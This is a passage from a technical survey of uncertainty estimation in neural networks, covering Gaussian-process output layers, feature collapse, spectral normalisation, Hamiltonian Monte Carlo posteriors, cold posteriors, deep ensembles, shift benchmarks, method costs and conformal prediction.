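|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.9999 |

At a distance of 3, the observation has almost no influence, so the prediction returns to the prior. In a classifier with a Gaussian process for each logit, every logit then has mean zero, so every class gets the same probability.

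With $N$ training points and noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$, let $K$ be the matrix of covariances between the training points, $k_*$ the vector of covariances between them and the new input, and $k_{**}$ the prior variance at the new input. Then

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k_{**} - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The variance depends on the kernel and on where the observations are, but not on the observed values, as in the classical Kalman filter. The kernel usually has a length scale that sets how quickly covariance falls with distance. The table uses a length scale of 1. With a length scale of 6, the variance at distance 3 would be only 0.22. What counts as "far" is therefore an assumption of the model, which users normally set by fitting the length scale to the data.

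The exact calculation takes time proportional to $N^3$, which is too slow for large datasets. A common approximation summarises the data with $m$ artificial inputs, called inducing points, and takes time proportional to $m^2N$.

### Measuring distance in features

Distance between raw images is a poor guide to similarity. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change more pixel values than replacing it with a picture of something else. Deep kernel learning therefore applies the kernel to a neural backbone's features instead, which is useful only if the backbone keeps unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because a network that separates cats from dogs can discard every difference that does not help with the task, including those that would distinguish both from a lorry. If it maps a lorry to a point 0.1 away from a training cat, the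 variance is $1 - e^{-0.01}$, or about 0.01, which indicates near certainty.

This failure is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two classes of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a single line, so a point from an empty area landed on one of the classes. The variance formula was still correct for its input features, but those features no longer distinguished the point from the training data.

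### Overfitting through the marginal likelihood

Deep kernel learning usually trains the backbone and the kernel together by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over all functions the process allows. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(y) = -\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log|K + \sigma_n^2 I|}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y}_{\text{data fit}}$$

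The complexity term penalises kernels that allow many different functions, so researchers initially expected it to prevent overfitting. The penalty works well for a kernel with a few parameters, but a backbone can add thousands or millions.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that the penalty can fail. They fitted 200 points from a curve with a small network that fed two features to a Gaussian process. The fit was jagged, and it was erratic outside the data. An ordinary network with the same backbone overfitted less, and a plain Gaussian process fitted the curve smoothly. In the combined model, the correlation between function values was close to 1 across the whole range of inputs.

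Their explanation is that once training has found the best overall amplitude for the kernel, the data-fit term equals $-N/2$, whatever the rest of the kernel looks like. Kernels then differ only in complexity, and one way to reduce it is to make all the points highly correlated.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), the originators of deep kernel learning, disputed this argument in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They pointed out that the best amplitude depends on how well the kernel fits the data, so fit still affects the objective through the complexity term. For example, suppose there are two training points and the noise variance is 1% of the signal variance. If the amplitude is fixed, raising the correlation between the points from 0 to 0.99 lowers the complexity penalty by 1.6 whatever the targets are. If the best amplitude is used at each correlation, the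 same change lowers the negative log marginal likelihood by 2.3 when both targets are 1, but raises it by 2.3 when they are 1 and −1. Whether the objective rewards correlating points therefore depends on their targets.

This weakens Ober and colleagues' explanation but not their measurements, in which a higher marginal likelihood accompanied worse predictions. In one experiment, they trained all the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 together with the Gaussian process to predict age from photographs of faces. Doubling the number of images in each training step from 100 to 200 raised the lower bound on the marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43 per image. The test error fell slightly, but the test NLL more than doubled, from 4.7 to 10.4. Small batches seem to have protected the model by adding noise to its training.

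Ober and colleagues also measured calibration on CIFAR-10. Data augmentation here means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images.

| Output layer | Data augmentation | Accuracy | ECE | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 79% | 0.18 | 2.05 |
| Gaussian process, backbone frozen | No | 78% | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian process, all layers trained | No | 79% | 0.15 | 1.13 |
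| Ordinary | Yes | 86% | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian process, backbone frozen | Yes | 86% | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian process, all layers trained | Yes | 86% | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Without augmentation, the Gaussian process nearly halved the NLL and lowered the ECE a little. Augmentation alone reduced both by more, and adding the Gaussian process to it left the ECE unchanged. An ECE of 0.09 is still large compared with the ECE after temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, which is a harder dataset.

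As a remedy, Ober and colleagues also gave the backbone's weights a distribution, drawing many sets of weights from an approximate posterior. On the age task, this improved the ordinary network's test NLL from 48.7 to −0.39. Adding the Gaussian process brought it to −0.42, so nearly all of the gain came from averaging over the backbone. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process contributed more, lowering the averaged network's ECE from 0.18 to 0.13.

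In their reply, Wilson and colleagues recommended other precautions, such as pretraining the backbone and freezing it, or maximising the probability of part of the data given the rest. They say the best option depends on the application, so a user still needs held-out data to choose one.

### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

Feature collapse has a more direct remedy, which is to limit how much the backbone can distort distances. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, began by asking what a classifier should predict if nothing is known about unfamiliar inputs and the aim is to limit the worst possible loss. For the Brier score and the log score, the answer is a mixture:

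$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{familiar})\;p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + P(\text{unfamiliar})\;\frac{1}{K}$$

If a ten-class model has a confidence of 0.9 in a class and there is a 30% chance that the input is familiar, the best prediction for that class is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. A classifier therefore needs to estimate how familiar an input is, and Liu and colleagues based their estimate on distance from the training data.

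For distances between features to be informative, the backbone $h$ should satisfy

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper one stops tiny changes to an input from moving its features a long way.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) uses the structure of a ResNet to limit how much each block changes the distances between its inputs. Each block adds a correction to its input. If the correction stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, the whole block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Spectral normalisation controls $c$ by shrinking any weight matrix whose largest stretching factor exceeds a chosen limit.

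The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$, two inputs at distance 3 stay at least 1.5 apart after one block, but after ten blocks the guaranteed distance is only 0.003. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the features stay apart in practice.

SNGP approximates its Gaussian process with a fixed number of random cosine functions of the features. This makes the output layer a linear model, and a Laplace approximation gives the posterior over its weights. A prediction takes a single pass through the network. However, a fixed number of weights can represent only limited uncertainty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. After 1,000 training points, the approximation gave wide intervals in the gap, but after a million, the intervals there were as narrow as where there was data.

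Their own method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), uses inducing points instead, and its intervals stayed wide in the gap. DUE also applies spectral normalisation to the batch normalisation layers, whose stretching factors reached about 12 in trained networks. SNGP does not constrain these layers. They compared the methods on a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer) trained on CIFAR-10. The ranking score is the chance that a random SVHN image gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image.

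| Method | Accuracy | Ranking score | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.2% | 0.932 | 1 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 1 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6% | 0.967 | 5 |

DUE achieved most of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary network with a fifth of the computation, though its accuracy was slightly lower. SNGP was only a little better than the ordinary network. Liu and colleagues had found SNGP competitive with ensembles, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as matching them, but this comparison does not support either claim when the task is telling the two datasets apart.

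van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute DUE's result to its limits on the backbone. Without them, one earlier form of deep kernel learning had a ranking score of 0.498, no better than chance, and with them it reached 0.959. However, the two versions also used different backbones. The unconstrained one was VGG-19, which lacks the added corrections of a ResNet, and the constrained one was the Wide ResNet, which scored 0.932 with no Gaussian process or constraint at all. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from changing the network.

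DUE also set $c$, the limit on each layer's stretching, to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. With $c$ above 1, the argument about residual blocks gives no lower limit on distances. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be correct, partly because layers that shrink the image can merge different inputs.

DUE was also tested on a regression problem, predicting how much individual infants would benefit from a programme of care. The model could refer the cases it was least sure about to an expert. When 10% of cases were referred, choosing them by DUE's uncertainty instead of at random cut the error on the rest from 0.91 to 0.48. For a network with MC dropout, the error fell less, from 1.10 to 0.76. In a harder version, the test cases differed more from the training cases and half of them were referred. There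 the dropout network's error fell by 45%, from 2.2 to 1.2, and DUE's by 36%, from 1.63 to 1.05. DUE still had the lower error in both versions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not calibration

All these scores measure how well the uncertainty *ranks* inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass are also calibrated as the data shift gradually away from the training set. The methods detected unfamiliar data well and could handle realistic tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image. But they were poorly calibrated under shift, which Postels and colleagues thought undermined their practical use.

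The two results are compatible because distance does not determine the error rate. Suppose a set of blurred photographs lies at a distance of 1 from the training features, where the kernel gives a variance of 0.63. The network might be right on 80% of them or on 40%, depending on how much blur disrupts its features. The variance would be the same in both cases, and the training data contain no blurred photographs from which to estimate the accuracy. The variance can still rank the photographs correctly if blurrier ones always lie further out.

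Exact probability calculations do not remove the problem either. Probabilistic circuits build a distribution over data from sums and products of simple distributions, arranged so that many probabilities can be computed exactly. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) trained one on SVHN and used the entropy of its predictions to flag unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of SVHN images, it flagged only 24% of the images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The circuit's calculations were exact for its fitted weights but left out uncertainty about those weights. Detection improved considerably when Ventola and colleagues calculated the variance that dropout would produce in the circuit.

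### Last layers on large pretrained networks

Large pretrained models have made output-layer methods more attractive, because a full posterior over billions of weights takes so much computation. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, measured what is lost by treating only the last layer as uncertain. They approximated each trained network as a linear function of its weights near their trained values, which makes it equivalent to a Gaussian process. They then compared letting all the weights vary with letting only the last layer's vary.

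The last-layer version had a lower test NLL on seven of nine regression datasets, though many of the differences were small. On image classification, neither version was consistently better. GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, was also fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were favourable. Ranking its answers by the spread of its predictions placed right answers above wrong ones 82% of the time with the last layer alone and 84% with all the weights, but this difference was within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 16 minutes instead of two and a half hours, and used 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71.

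In a theoretical comparison of randomly initialised networks, the full version had an advantage only when training examples far outnumbered the features in the last layer. This is common in practice, and a standard ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 such features and 1.28 million ImageNet training images. But in the smaller networks that Wilson and colleagues trained, the advantage disappeared during training.

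They conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. The experiments do not establish this, because both versions are approximations around the same trained network, and neither includes the different features that another training run might have learned. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* identifies the same limitation in SNGP. Ensembles do include features from different training runs, and they were the strongest method in Wilson and colleagues' image tests wherever there was enough computing power to run them.

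Feature quality also matters for language models. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) puts a distribution over a language model's last layer and fits it by maximising the ELBO, while small added matrices called adapters adjust the rest of the network. The paper argues that standard adapters effectively use too few directions, which harms the last layer's uncertainty estimates, and it restructures the adapters to use more.

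Another option is to freeze the pretrained backbone, so that training cannot collapse its features to raise the marginal likelihood. In Ober and colleagues' larger-batch experiments on CIFAR-10, a frozen backbone also gave a better test NLL than continued training, 1.07 against 1.45. *GP-Adapter* (2026) takes image and text features from a frozen CLIP model and fits separate Gaussian processes for each class to a few labelled examples, using their means and variances to detect unfamiliar images. But if CLIP maps an unfamiliar image close to a familiar class, the Gaussian process cannot separate them.

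*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) extends the idea beyond the output layer to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how strongly each piece of the input influences the others. It tests calibration on three image and three text datasets, and robustness on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other damage. Every method in its calibration tests uses the same transformer backbone and training procedure, so any difference in the results should come from how the methods handle uncertainty. DUE's comparison of constrained and unconstrained networks lacked that control.

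## Weight posteriors, ensembles and dropout compared under distribution shift

Variational dropout, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and last-layer methods all approximate a posterior that nobody can compute exactly for a large network. When their uncertainty is wrong, the approximation may be the cause, in which case a more faithful one should do better. Testing this requires a near-exact posterior for comparison, which takes an enormous amount of computation.

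### Sampling the posterior

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws weights from the posterior itself instead of fitting a simpler distribution. Its samples follow the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. Each new sample takes three steps:

1. Treat the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest.
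2. Give the particle a random push and simulate its slide for a fixed time, in many small steps.
3. Accept the final position as the next sample or stay at the old one, using a random test that corrects for errors in the simulation.

Each small step of the simulation needs the gradient over the whole training set, whereas ordinary training uses small batches. Izmailov and colleagues set the simulated time per sample to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a prior variance of 0.2 and steps of 0.00001, one sample took about 70,000 gradients. They ran three separate chains on 512 processors, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 720 in all. That took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, enough to train 200,000 networks at 300 passes each.

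Even these samples may not capture the whole posterior. By a standard test that compares variation between chains with variation within them, the three chains agreed on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights failed badly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples on damaged images and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some kinds of damage, far more than it varied within a chain. The samples are still probably the best available approximation of a posterior for a network of this kind.

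### Familiar, unfamiliar and damaged images

On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging over the HMC samples gave higher accuracy and a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. It also beat ensembles on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable.

Even on familiar data, the most exact posterior predicted better but was not clearly better calibrated. A single ordinary network had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), and the other methods were about equally good. On CIFAR-100, a simple variational approximation with an independent normal distribution for each weight was particularly well calibrated.

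Its individual samples may have been very overconfident. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior over weights favours networks that predict extreme probabilities, and that averaging the samples corrects the overconfidence. If 80 of 100 samples give "dog" a probability of 0.99 and the other 20 give it 0.01, the average is 0.79. For some test images, the samples did switch between probabilities near 1 and near 0 for the right class.

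HMC's confidence also distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other images slightly better than an ensemble's did. Each score below is the probability that the model is less confident on an unfamiliar image than on a CIFAR-10 image.

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

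ODIN and Mahalanobis are built only for detection, and neither needs a posterior. Both did far better than HMC on the house-number images, so anyone who only wants to detect such images has little reason to sample weights.

Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC performed worst of the methods they compared on damaged images. They measured accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10-C, which has 16 kinds of damage at five strengths. Ensembles were consistently more robust, as was stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that adds noise to ordinary training steps and needs much less computation than HMC. When the damage was severe, even a single ordinary network did better than the average over HMC samples.

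### Directions the training data leave undetermined

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) attributes this result to weights that the training data don't constrain. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black (value 0) in every training image. A weight attached to one of these pixels has no effect on any training prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the weight to zero instead.

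The difference matters only when a test image has noise in its corners. Suppose noise raises 100 of these pixels to 0.5, and each of their weights has a prior variance of 0.2. The pixels then add a random amount, with variance 100 × 0.5² × 0.2 = 5, to the input of every unit in the first layer. A rectified linear unit that should have received −1 and output 0 now outputs 0.48 on average. Averaging over more samples does not remove this error, because the unit cuts off negative values but not positive ones. In the ordinarily trained network, the weights on these pixels are zero, so the noise has no effect.

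Pixels that vary can cause the same problem if they always vary together. For example, suppose a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained on 100 examples in which both inputs equal 1 and the targets have noise of variance 1. The data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ precisely but leave the difference $w_1 - w_2$ at its prior. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the prediction at (1, 1) has a variance of 0.01 under the exact posterior. If damage changes the input to (1, 0), the variance rises to 0.50.

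The best approximation with independent normal distributions gives each weight a variance of only 0.0099, and gives the prediction at (1, 0) the same variance. This approximation describes the posterior poorly, but it happens to protect the model when damage breaks the usual relation between inputs, so an inaccurate approximation can be more robust than the exact posterior.

The exact posterior follows correctly from its assumptions, but its prior treats a weight on a corner pixel as no less likely to matter than one on a central pixel, and the training data provide no evidence against this. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* therefore proposes a prior under which first-layer weights vary little in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. The weights that the data leave undetermined may also help with detecting unfamiliar images, because networks sampled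 from the posterior give different predictions when an image breaks the usual relations between pixels. This variation helps the model reject an image of a house number, but it also makes the model worse at classifying a slightly noisy photograph of a dog.

### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC experiments, Florian Wenzel and colleagues had reported a different problem. In their tests, networks averaged over the Bayesian posterior did worse than a single ordinary network, and they did much better with a "cold" posterior:

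$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$. This temperature applies to the distribution over weights, whereas the one in temperature scaling applies to the logits. If the posterior is normal, $T = 0.1$ divides its variance by ten. This is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match, much as dividing the penalty by 3 in variational dropout triples the data. If a posterior has to be sharpened this way to predict well, something in the model must be wrong, and researchers have proposed three explanations.

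Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. The HMC results are evidence against this, at least on familiar data. Izmailov and colleagues tried a wide range of prior variances at $T = 1$, and all of them beat ordinary training. On the film reviews, they also compared a normal prior with two alternatives, a mixture of two normals and a heavier-tailed logistic distribution. Accuracy was 86.6% with the normal prior, 86.3% with the mixture and 86.9% with the logistic, and ECE was 0.029, 0.025 and 0.024 respectively. In the experiments with damaged images, however, the prior was still important under shift.

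Izmailov and colleagues attributed the advantage of cold posteriors to data augmentation. Cropped and mirrored copies provide additional information about the right function, but the usual likelihood formula doesn't account for it, so the posterior is wider than it should be. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the advantage disappeared. This does not explain the original result on film reviews, because cropping and mirroring don't apply to text. For that task, HMC had its best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T = 1$, so the earlier result may have been due to a less exact sampler.

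Laurence Aitchison proposed a third explanation in 2020, based on how people build datasets. Suppose an image enters the collection only if three people independently give it the same label. If a network gives that label a probability $p$, the probability that all three people choose it is $p^3$. The usual likelihood uses $p$, as if only one person had labeled the image, and a temperature of one third on the likelihood would correct this. On this view, for carefully curated data, a cold posterior is closer to the right Bayesian answer than the standard posterior is.

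These explanations are compatible, and both augmentation and curation imply that the standard likelihood gives the data too little weight. Neither explains why lowering the temperature in the HMC experiments made predictions on damaged images much more robust. This probably happened because a temperature of 0.1 cuts the variance of the undetermined weights to a tenth of the prior's.

### Deep ensembles

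A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks that have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. The networks tend to agree where the training data constrain them and to differ elsewhere, so the average becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

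An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities never has a higher NLL than the members have on average. If two networks assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Averaging can still worsen calibration. It lowers confidence wherever the members disagree and usually raises accuracy, so an ensemble of individually calibrated members can be underconfident.

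Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are a kind of Bayesian inference. Those who think so point out that the posterior of a deep network has many separate peaks, each corresponding to a different solution. A variational or Laplace approximation usually describes the area around one peak, while an ensemble includes solutions from several. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles matched HMC's predictions more closely than standard variational inference did, and about as closely as Langevin dynamics did.

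Standard ensemble training does nothing to make the members' spread match the posterior. If a linear model has a single best set of weights, training leads every member to it from any starting point. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is then zero, even after only ten observations. To correct this, Osband and colleagues proposed adding a different fixed random function to each member before training and perturbing its training targets. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, this makes the members exact samples from the posterior.

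An ordinary ensemble is therefore best seen as an approximation that works well for reasons specific to deep networks. Closeness to the posterior is also a doubtful reason to prefer a method under shift, since HMC did worse than ensembles on corrupted images.

### Posteriors built around one trained network

The Laplace approximation, applied to the last layer in an earlier section, can also cover all the weights. If the training loss, summed over examples, has curvature $h$ in some direction in weight space and the prior has variance $1/\lambda$, the posterior variance in that direction is $1/(h + \lambda)$. With a prior variance of 0.2, the posterior variance is 0.2 where the curvature is zero and about 0.001 where it is 1,000.

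The full covariance matrix is far too large to store. For a network with 25 million weights, it has about $6 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or 2,500 terabytes at four bytes each. Users therefore keep only the diagonal, one block per layer, or the few directions with the most curvature.

The approximation can also be inaccurate in directions where the loss is flat at the trained weights, because it spreads the weights widely there. A network is not linear in its weights, so the loss may rise further out, and weights drawn from the wide distribution can fit even the training data badly. The usual remedy is to replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. A direction that has no effect on the training predictions near the trained weights then has no effect on them at any distance.

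It is even possible to build a posterior from those directions alone. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of all the training predictions with respect to the weights. A change $v$ in the weights leaves the linearised predictions unchanged if $Jv = 0$. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions that do matter, the posterior is

$$w \sim N\bigl(w^*,\ s^2(I - P)\bigr)$$

where $w^*$ are the trained weights and $s^2$ sets the scale. In the earlier model with two equal inputs, the only free direction raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount. With $s = 1$, the variance of the prediction is $(x_1 - x_2)^2/2$. It is 0 at (3, 3), which follows the pattern of the training data, and 2 at (3, 1), which doesn't.

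This construction clearly signals when an input is unfamiliar, but it cannot calibrate a network on familiar data. Its variance there is close to zero, so an overconfident network stays overconfident. The training data also do not determine $s$. Doubling $s^2$ doubles every variance without changing how the inputs rank by variance, so a user would have to set the scale on held-out data, as with a temperature.

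### Benchmarks with increasing shift

Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues designed the test on damaged images that Izmailov and colleagues later copied. In 2019 Ovadia's team compared ordinary networks, temperature scaling, deep ensembles, and both MC dropout and variational inference, each applied either to the whole network or to only its last layer. The data included rotated digits, damaged versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, news articles and records of ad clicks. Every method's accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not predict good calibration under shift.

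Temperature scaling was well calibrated on ordinary test data but became less so than ensembles as the shift increased, because the temperature stays fixed. Suppose a two-class network is right 90% of the time and scaling has set its typical logit gap to 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.90. If blur lowers accuracy to 60% without shrinking the gap, the confidence remains 0.90 and the calibration error rises from zero to 0.30. In an ensemble, the blur may affect the members differently, and their disagreement could lower the averaged confidence.

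Ensembles were the most reliable method overall in that benchmark, and five members gave most of the benefit. Variational inference looked promising on small image datasets but was hard to make work on larger datasets.

Artificial blur and noise may not represent the shifts that occur in real use. In 2023, Florian Seligmann and colleagues tested methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. They combined the two families of methods by training several networks, fitting an approximate posterior around each, and averaging their predictions. This generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin over a single approximate posterior.

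The exception was fine-tuning large pretrained language models, where ensembling helped little. A likely reason is that the members all start from the same pretrained weights and end up too similar to disagree usefully. Variational inference over the last layer was the most accurate method there. The best calibrated was SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to successive weights from late in training. Most developers now start from a pretrained model, so this result may matter more to them than the gains from ensembling in other settings.

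Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether a system can use uncertainty to decide when to reject a network's prediction. Their score combines the accuracy of the accepted predictions with the share accepted. They ranked 15 combinations of network and uncertainty measure on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, using both ordinary and shifted test data.

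| Type of network | Average rank, best measure | Average rank, worst measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| MC dropout | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Ordinary network, softmax only | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Variational weights (Flipout) | 12.2 | 13.1 |

Ensembles did best when uncertainty was measured by the share of members that disagreed with the majority. With other measures, their advantage was small or absent. Part of the advantage came from accuracy, because ensembles made fewer mistakes and the score rises with accuracy. MC dropout did about as well as an ordinary softmax, even though it needs many forward passes instead of one.

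The poor result for variational weights came mostly from training. Weiss and Tonella replaced the layers of existing networks with Flipout layers, which give each weight a distribution and vary the noise between examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 82% to about 70%, and some runs failed altogether. They conclude that swapping the layers without redesigning and tuning the network is a bad idea, not that such networks are always worse. They measured how well uncertainty detects errors, so their results don't show which method is best calibrated.

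### Two small comparisons from 2026

A carefully tuned variational network can be the best calibrated of the three. Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026), in *Beyond Car Sharing*, wanted to lend the idle computers in parked and moving cars to nearby users, which requires forecasting the computing power available around each mobile phone mast. They simulated this supply for 45 masts from a week of taxi journeys in Beijing, counting each taxi as 275 TOPS (trillion operations per second). They trained each model on four days of data and used it to forecast one second ahead on the sixth day.

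| | Variational network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Average coverage error at four levels | 13.2 points | 19.8 points | 18.0 points |
| Median width of 95% intervals | 287 TOPS | 1,006 TOPS | 313 TOPS |
| Median absolute error | 36 TOPS | 35 TOPS | 20 TOPS |

The variational network's 95% intervals were the narrowest and came closest to their nominal coverage, although the ensemble's forecasts were more accurate. Their 95.7% coverage is partly a result of tuning, because Lobato and colleagues used the fifth day's data to choose a temperature that made the 95% interval right. Across the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the average coverage error was still 13.2 percentage points. The intervals were also too narrow at the steadiest masts and too wide at the busiest ones, so no single temperature could have corrected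 both. The test involved little distribution shift, since the forecasts were for one second ahead on the day after the tuning data.

The other study shows why it matters which part of the uncertainty one checks. In *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) used a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it loses its permanent magnetism. They call their model a Bayesian neural network, but it is an MC dropout network that also outputs a variance. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated and actual coverage over ten random splits of the data.

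| Uncertainty | Calibration error | Average stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout network, total | 0.039 | 123 K |
| Dropout network, aleatoric only | 0.055 | 117 K |
| Dropout network, epistemic only | 0.256 | 36 K |
| Gaussian process | 0.099 | 159 K |
| Ensemble of random forests | 0.254 | 45 K |

The network's root-mean-square error was 156 K. If the errors were normally distributed, 90% intervals based on epistemic uncertainty alone would contain only about 29% of the measured values. The epistemic estimate could still be correct, because it concerns the average value for a composition, while each measurement also contains noise. Only the total uncertainty should match the errors. The forest ensemble was overconfident for the same reason, since Wager and colleagues used only the spread between its members.

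The variance output supplied over 90% of the total variance, and removing the dropout spread raised the calibration error only slightly, so the good total calibration is weak evidence about dropout. Random splits also favour the variance output, because its training data resemble the test data. For new kinds of material, calibration would depend much more on the epistemic part.

In another experiment, on about 300 magnet compositions, a Gaussian process predicted two magnetic properties more accurately than the other models, but discarding its most uncertain predictions raised the average error on the rest. For one of the properties, the dropout network's epistemic uncertainty also stopped being useful once the most uncertain predictions were removed. Wager and colleagues chose each dropout network partly for how well its uncertainty ranked errors in these experiments, which gave dropout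 an advantage over the Gaussian process.

### What each method costs

The methods differ more in cost than in measured calibration. The table compares them with a single ordinary network.

| Method | Training | Passes per prediction | Networks' worth of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1, plus fitting one number | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 10 to 30 | 1 |
| Variational weights, independent normals | 1 or more, with more tuning | 10 or more | 2 |
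| Laplace approximation, diagonal | 1, plus a pass through the data | 10 or more | 2 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| HMC, as on CIFAR-10 | About 200,000 | 720 | 720 |

An ensemble of five takes a lot of compute to train but less per prediction than MC dropout with 20 passes, so the ensemble may use less compute overall in a system that makes billions of predictions. Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 members or passes were enough for nearly all the benefit in rejecting errors, more than the five that Ovadia and colleagues suggested. Five separate training runs are impractical for a large language model, which leaves the last-layer methods of the previous section or ensembles of small added parts.

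### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees coverage, but conformal prediction can add a guarantee to any of them. The simplest version needs a trained model and $n$ held-out examples:

1. For each held-out example, compute a score for how badly the model missed, such as the error divided by the stated standard deviation, $|y - \mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
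3. For a new input, state the interval $\mu(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$.

With 99 held-out examples and a target of 90%, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. The new example's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others, so it is at most $q$ with probability at least 90%. This holds for any model. If the network's standard deviations are all three times too small, $q$ is three times as large as it would otherwise be, so the intervals still reach the target coverage on average.

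A better estimate of uncertainty still helps, because it makes the intervals narrow where predictions are accurate and wide where they aren't. With a constant $\sigma(x)$, every interval has the same width.

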